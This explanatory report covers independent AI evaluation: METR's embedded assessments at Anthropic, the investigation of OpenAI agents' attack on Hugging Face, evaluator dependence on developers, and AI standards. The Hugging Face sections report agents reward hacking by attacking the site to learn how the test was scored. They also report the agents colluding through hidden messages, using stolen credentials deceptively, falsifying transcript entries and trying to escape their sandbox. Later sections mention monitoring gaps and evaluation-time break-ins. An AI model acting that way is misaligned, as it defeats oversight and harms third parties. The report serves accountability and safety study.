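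### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues describe a small exercise in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, and a developer's agents may write code or run experiments with little supervision.

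The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One could have left some agents' work largely unmonitored, and METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot it. This is good evidence for the main claim made for embedded assessments, because testing the model through an interface could not have revealed a fault in the systems around it.

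The exercise is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring as a whole. One METR employee examined part of its defences for three weeks, and the weaknesses they found do not show how many remained. The exercise also did not measure how often Anthropic's agents misbehave, since its purpose was to find out whether the company would notice if they did.

METR was also running a broader pilot at the time, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents working inside these companies.

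### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

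OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. The questions covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had added the last question, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

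The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that ExploitGym contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

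The investigators had planned to stay for two days but came back twice because their data were incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators checked the larger set by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An evaluator who had received one package of files by email would have found it much harder to notice the gap and get it filled.

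The evidence still had gaps. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and, by its own account, barred its researchers from accessing it too. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not inspect the infrastructure themselves. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out others that were better hidden.

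Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

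The agreed scope excluded some of the most important questions for public safety: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would be adequate, how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened before. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

Some commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that using GPT-5.6 Sol would be disastrous if AI models were conspiring. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators back in, and that having the investigators' account was much better than having only the company's. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it offers no independent support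 for the claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### When an outsider accepts the conclusion and faults the argument

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The company had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. It argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

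METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its reasoning but did not carry out an inspection. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

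How long a safety conclusion holds depends on why the model was judged safe. If its training and safeguards work, its successor may be safe for the same reason, but reassurance based on a model's limited capability disappears as models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. The October review therefore supports a judgement about the models of last summer but gives much less reason for confidence in later ones.

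METR has reached a similar verdict on another risk, that AI might automate AI research and speed up progress dangerously. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's February report, including METR's own tests. The evidence in the report would not have persuaded it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

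### Assessments since September 2026

Embedded assessment has since grown from two short visits into a continuing arrangement, at least at Anthropic. In September the company engaged METR to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, that work was initially set to last eight weeks.

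In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the narrower job of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. OpenAI's chief executive has also promised evaluators employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

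METR's November estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic came from a separate project that began before these announcements. Four METR researchers worked at the company for 11 weeks, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

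Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from public information, and they cannot properly check it because Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, although that is still better than relying on Anthropic alone.

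### Harms that a test before release misses

Many tests take place shortly before a company releases a model, and critics object to this timing. Much of the harm occurs later, when millions of people use the model in ways no tester tried. Ryan reports Anthropic's own warning that people extract dangerous information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. Safeguards can also fail after release. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological misuse.

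Other harms occur before a model reaches a pre-release test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a policy of testing models before release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before release, ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had switched off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the exercise, as testers commonly do, so the model was not running as it would for the public.

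Safety evaluations can cause harm. The four break-ins by Claude models happened during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration error connected models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Exame reports that in another evaluation Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which ended up as spam. Anthropic has since restricted internet access in its internal evaluations.

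Some harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are too serious to discover only after release. A company also cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the last useful time to test such a model is before release. These are good reasons to keep pre-release tests, but they don't show that those tests are sufficient.

Charnock and colleagues would add continuous embedded assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a special investigation after any serious incident. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, and they warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for companies to keep systematic records of their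 agents' misbehaviour and for independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation.

These proposals deal well with harm inside the company, where evaluators can watch agents at work and test whether a fix continues to work. They do less about harm among customers. Reuters reports that even the METR team at Anthropic cannot see customer data. There are good privacy reasons for this restriction, but it prevents the evaluators with the best view of Anthropic's own use of its models from directly observing how others use them.

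## Who controls an evaluation: money, access, publication and equipment

Even METR's team at Anthropic, which has wider access than any other outside evaluator, sees only what the company has agreed to show it. A developer may also pay for an evaluation, approve the report or supply the computers that run the tests. Each of these gives it a way to reward a mild report or punish a harsh one. Critics of this dependence reason roughly as follows:

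1. Evaluators depend on developers for pay or access.
2. Evaluators who depend on a company write more lenient reports about it.
3. Readers cannot tell a lenient report from a strict one.
4. A favourable report is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

An evaluator who hopes for another invitation can help the company without lying, by giving it the benefit of the doubt, softening a sentence or agreeing to leave out an awkward question.

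### What leniency does to a favourable report

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and that a strict evaluator passes 95 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. The evaluator then passes 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so the chance that a model that passes is unsafe is 20 in 780, or 2.6 per cent. If a lenient evaluator passes the same 760 safe models but 60 per cent of the unsafe ones, or 120, that chance rises to 120 in 880, or 13.6 per cent.

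The lenient report still lowers the estimated risk from the 20 per cent assumed before testing. But the estimate remains more than five times as high as after a strict report, and the two reports may be identical. A reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the risk at 140 in 1,660, or 8.4 per cent. That reader trusts a strict evaluator less than it deserves, so strict evaluators also have a reason to want proof of independence.

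These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how much relying on developers changes what evaluators report. The evidence on this is better in older industries than in AI.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit under a scheme that the state's High Court set up in 1996. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator for two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

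Researchers placed about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new auditing rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers went back to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors.

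Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. According to independent measurements, 59 per cent did. The auditors therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88 per cent, which is worse than the lenient evaluator in the example. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement was not just due to hiring more honest people. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

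This is strong evidence that dependence can corrupt an audit, but it does not show which reform fixed the problem. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their results were checked all at once, then added the bonus for accuracy. The repeat measurements may have caused much of the improvement. If so, a central fund for AI evaluations would achieve little unless somebody also repeated some of the tests.

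Pollution tests are easier to repeat than AI safety evaluations. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a number that everyone accepts, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is safe. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory. More truthful reports about AI might have less effect in a country where no public body can act on them.

### Bond ratings and fire tests

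Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings until the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, and then Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match.

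Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks used this system to sell securities built out of risky mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An agency could therefore lose business just by being stricter than its competitors. Leniency was only part of the cause of the failure. The agencies' models also underestimated how many mortgages would default together, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too.

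Fire insurers provided the initial money for Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety testing organisation founded in Chicago in 1894 by William Merrill, an electrical engineer. The insurers had to pay when a faulty lamp or cable burned down a building, so a lenient test would have cost them money. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' support, but the organisation's mark of approval kept its value. One likely reason is that insurers and building inspectors still relied on the mark and would have noticed if approved products kept catching fire.

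Nobody ran a comparison like the one in Gujarat for Underwriters Laboratories, so its history only suggests that a tester can take a manufacturer's money and stay strict if somebody else suffers from its mistakes and can see them. This arrangement could work for ordinary AI failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives away refunds, and insurers would soon learn whose tests to trust. It probably could not work for the worst AI risks, because an insurer can lose no more than it owns and so has little extra reason to care about harm far beyond that. Insurers also cannot learn whose tests to trust from catastrophes that have not happened yet.

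### What AI evaluators accept from developers

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by Wijk and colleagues' estimate. Both decisions followed its standing policy. METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

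METR refused a fee but still did not have full control over its report. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's comments. To help readers judge the effect, they stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

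Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's need for access can shape a report even when no fee is involved, although nobody outside the team can tell how much it changed this one.

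In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This is a second-hand account with no evaluators named, but it agrees with METR's footnote.

There is also good evidence that evaluators who depend on a company are not always lenient toward it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* faulted the argument in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access in October, and METR published another critical review within a week. An evaluator has little reason to invent criticism of a company it depends on, so these reviews are more believable than praise would have been. However, they come from one well-known evaluator, and a smaller one with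 a single large client might find it harder to be so blunt.

Dependence can also affect what an evaluator examines, and readers may not notice this if every sentence in the report is true. OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered, and Fortune (2026) reports that critics asked why the investigation had left out the agents' earlier attempts to break out of their test environment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns more generally that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as an endorsement of the whole system. Her company sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide them, but she is right that the White House accord of September 2026, in which developers promised independent assessments, did not define independence.

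### Anthropic's terms for Accenture, METR and SecureBio

Anthropic has chosen to pay one of its evaluators, Accenture's Faculty, directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and, The Straits Times reports, thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

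Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to help large firms adopt Claude, so a harsh report from Faculty could hurt a product that its parent company helps to sell. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but the joint group appears to conflict with the condition on other business.

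Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, economic and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Only some of Anthropic's evaluators have that freedom. SecureBio, the biosecurity group, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

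Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but not what was removed. These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

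Even generous terms can leave readers with little to check, as with METR's heavily redacted November report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted this drawback but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up as well. The second reason is serious, since a faster race would increase the danger that METR was measuring. But secrecy will often serve both a company's business and public safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two motivated a given decision.

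### The dismissals at OpenAI

An investigator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, presents both sides.

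Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

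Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for an earlier task and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three thought the stated reasons were pretexts and warned that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak up or work with outsiders.

OpenAI replied that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its full statement, published in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust was more serious than the researchers' letter described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with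 outside assessors. It did not publish its evidence, and METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it has legitimate reasons to keep personnel files private. The researchers also have an interest in how people see their departure.

The dismissals could weaken future investigations even if all three were justified. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to say little to the next investigators. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that risk, as would the private staff interviews METR proposed on 14 October. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's employees have become more guarded.

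### Taking decisions away from the developer

Most proposed remedies remove one of the developer's powers over the evaluator and leave others in place.

| Remedy | What the developer no longer decides | Nearest existing model | What the developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Which evaluator earns its money | Drug companies' fees for US government reviews of new medicines | What the evaluator sees, and the size of the fund if contributions are voluntary |
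| Assignment by a third party | Who evaluates it | Expert reviews that Britain's financial regulator can order | What the evaluator sees, and which records exist |
| Fixed access rights | What the evaluator sees | Researchers' rights to data under the EU's Digital Services Act | The choice and pay of the evaluator |
| Editorial control | What the report concludes | METR's terms at Anthropic | Whom it invites next time |

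Kalkar and colleagues propose combining the pooled fund with assignment by a third party. A law would require companies to pay fees into the fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose the evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The company could object to a choice by showing a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick an evaluator it expected to be more lenient. The administrator would pay evaluators for each completed stage of work, whatever they found.

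The plan also sets aside part of the fund for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat and directly addresses readers' inability to detect leniency. An evaluator that knows another team may repeat its work has a reason to be accurate even if it wants to please the company. Repeating tests is expensive, however, because a second team would need the same access as the first, and the company would have to protect its secrets from both.

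Some existing funding models are weaker precedents than they look. Compulsory fees on listed companies fund the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but that board oversees auditors, whom the companies still hire and pay themselves. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trust protects the Oversight Board from month to month, but the board still needs Meta to add money to it. The fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration are a closer match because the agency itself reviews medicines and decides whether they can be sold, but most countries have no such regulator for AI.

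Access is a bigger obstacle for METR than money. Evaluators paid from a pooled fund would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an independent arbitrator whose decisions on disputed access requests would bind the company. Evaluators could also report when they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company would gain nothing by withholding it. Audits outside the AI industry can need such a rule too. When Michigan's state auditor examined an automated system for unemployment benefits, the agency using it could not supply complete or timely data because it relied on an outside developer for the data.

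Researchers who test models without a company's invitation need a different right, protection from punishment. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviews the policies of seven leading developers and finds that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The developers' terms of service generally forbade attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so researchers who tested a model for dangers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish research done in good faith. This would allow a wider range of people to test released models without developers choosing who they were, but it would not give them access to unreleased models or internal systems.

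None of these remedies helps much if evaluators and developers share the same assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, and that people in both groups tend to worry about the same risks. Even an administrator who chose at random from this pool would pick somebody with those views. Kalkar and colleagues propose bringing in people from other fields and testing evaluators' competence. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger market, but that doesn't make their point about shared views less plausible.

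Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations often do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Voluntary evaluation may therefore get more cooperation from willing companies, but unwilling companies may never invite an evaluator.

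### Twelve African projects and the machines behind them

METR could refuse OpenAI's money, but it needed OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limits so that it could finish quickly. Evaluators with fewer resources depend on other organisations for much more of their equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines how this affects their independence. It covers twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten institutes in joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes.

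Their framework has four dimensions:

- Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and access to models.
- Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including how long they have them and who can withdraw them.
- Adequacy asks whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform.
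- Independence is the ability to choose targets, publish results and repeat the work without needing another organisation's approval.

The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories, found more than 200 possible sources and assessed 47 of them in detail. Twelve projects met their criteria. Three researchers coded each project separately with a shared set of definitions, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They used descriptive categories such as "partial" and "high" because they thought numerical scores would suggest more precision than the evidence allowed.

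| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or no resources used | 5 | Partial in three; limited to critique or analysis in two |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, fully or partly | 3 | High in two; partial in one |

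Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages, shows that a group can design an evaluation without fully controlling it. Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, but the team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. Although the team published its results independently, it could see only the models' outputs and could not have continued if the companies had withdrawn access.

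By contrast, South African universities ran SAfriSenti, a project on the sentiment of posts in five southern African languages, on their own computers and on paid cloud services. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation grant. Both projects achieved high independence at modest cost, but they were small and specialised, and the study gives no evidence that the same budgets would pay for a thorough test of a frontier model.

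Equipment was not always the main obstacle. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans for a study by researchers in Barcelona, who ran the entire analysis on one ordinary graphics card. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper records no African role in the design or analysis. A better computer alone would not have changed this, because the hospitals would also have needed specialists with time for the work and a say in its design.

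### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Kenya is the only African member of the international network. In the network's February 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran the tests and built the scoring tools. When the network tested AI agents in July 2025, Kenya had a larger role. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material, judged results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests.

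There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and of these only Kenya ran no tests. Kenya influenced the questions but did not gain the means to run them again after the exercise ended.

This arrangement may have affected the quality of the results. AI models scored much of the July exercise and disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. The records cannot show that more control would have prevented the errors, and automated scorers are often weaker in languages with less training data,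 whoever runs them.

Low income does not fully explain Kenya's position, because Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in the joint tests and did similar work on Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies partly in how the network divides its work. They suggest that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, with its own scoring, get direct access to models, and keep the tools it helped to build. They also want developers and cloud companies to offer access for several years at a time, because none of the programmes they examined renewed automatically.

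The study is limited by its reliance on published documents. These may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record does not prove that Kenya never ran a model. Documents also cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models or had agreed to specialise in other work. The twelve projects are those with enough public evidence to code, not a representative sample of African evaluation. Two of the three joint exercises are also among the twelve projects because Kenya took part in them, so the comparison with other countries is not independent confirmation.

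The link between resources and independence also follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of it, so a team without its own resources cannot score highly. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the narrower finding that no team that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence.

Some of Adan and colleagues' classifications are also open to dispute. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder could not withdraw it during the project, but Sunbird still needs a new grant to continue. They classify the South African company Lelapa AI, which used free credits from Microsoft, as having partial control of its infrastructure, but classify AfroBench, which used free credits from Google and OpenAI, as under outside control. Both projects received the same rating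 for independence, so the difference matters little to the main finding, but it shows how much the classifications depend on the coders' judgement. The researchers plan to interview participants in the joint tests, which could establish whether Kenya asked to run the models itself.

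## Technical standards: how a private specification comes to bind others

A technical standard is a written specification of how a product must work or how a company must act. Developers who write one gain influence when other companies adopt it, much as Singapore did in the joint tests of AI agents, where it used its own rules to score tasks that Kenyan staff had written. Nobody has to follow a standard just because a company has published it, but some private standards become almost impossible to avoid, even where no legislature has voted on them.

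### Connecting products and governing conduct

Some standards let products work together, as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol does for AI models and outside software tools such as calendars and databases. Without a shared protocol, programmers may have to write a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a tool, so ten models and 100 tools could need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With the protocol, each model's maker writes one connector that sends requests in the agreed form and each tool's maker writes one that answers them, so 10 + 100 = 110 are enough.

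Other standards cover how a company manages its work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct measures that fail. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation's management system.

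An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the safety of a particular model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, four months before it released Claude Opus 4. Customers could not have learned from the certificate whether that model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

Standards for connecting products often spread without enforcement because a product that ignores them won't work with others. If a toolmaker departs from the Model Context Protocol, for example, models cannot use its product. Safety tests lack this incentive, since a developer that skips one saves money and its product works as well as before.

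### Two games

Suppose two firms must each choose between standards A and B. Firm 1 prefers A, perhaps because it wrote A, and Firm 2 prefers B, but their products are worthless unless they use the same standard. The first number in each cell is Firm 1's payoff and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

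Both matches are stable without an inspector to enforce them. Once the firms have settled on A, Firm 2 would still prefer that both used B, but its payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched alone.

The firms may fail to match. If they choose at the same time without talking, the game has another equilibrium, in which each picks its own favourite 60 per cent of the time. They then match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and earn 1.2 each on average. If they agreed on a standard, even the firm that gave up its favourite would earn 2. A standards body can therefore help both firms just by getting them to talk.

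A firm that moves first can set the standard alone. If Firm 1 publishes standard A and visibly commits to it, Firm 2 will adopt it too, because its payoff is 2 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that A also does 4 units of harm to the public and B does none. The total value to the firms and the public is then 5 − 4 = 1 for A and 5 for B, but Firm 1 still chooses A and Firm 2 still follows. Wide adoption of a standard is therefore good evidence that it suits the firms that use it, but not that it suits anyone else.

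Two developers deciding whether to run a safety test face a different game. If both run the test, public trust in AI rises and each earns 3. If only one runs it, that developer earns 1, while the other benefits from the trust without paying for the test and earns 4. If neither runs it, each earns 2. A developer earns 1 more by skipping the test whatever the other does, so both skip it, although each would earn more if both ran it.

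An expected penalty above 1 reverses the result. If auditors catch only one skipped test in ten, the penalty itself must exceed 10. A conduct standard therefore usually needs inspection as well as punishment, unless customers can see for themselves who follows it and will pay more for compliance.

### What happened with the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic's protocol fits the first game fairly well. Anthropic moved first and charged nothing, and its main competitors followed. This does not prove that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have preferred something else, since they may have thought the protocol was good enough and the matter not worth contesting.

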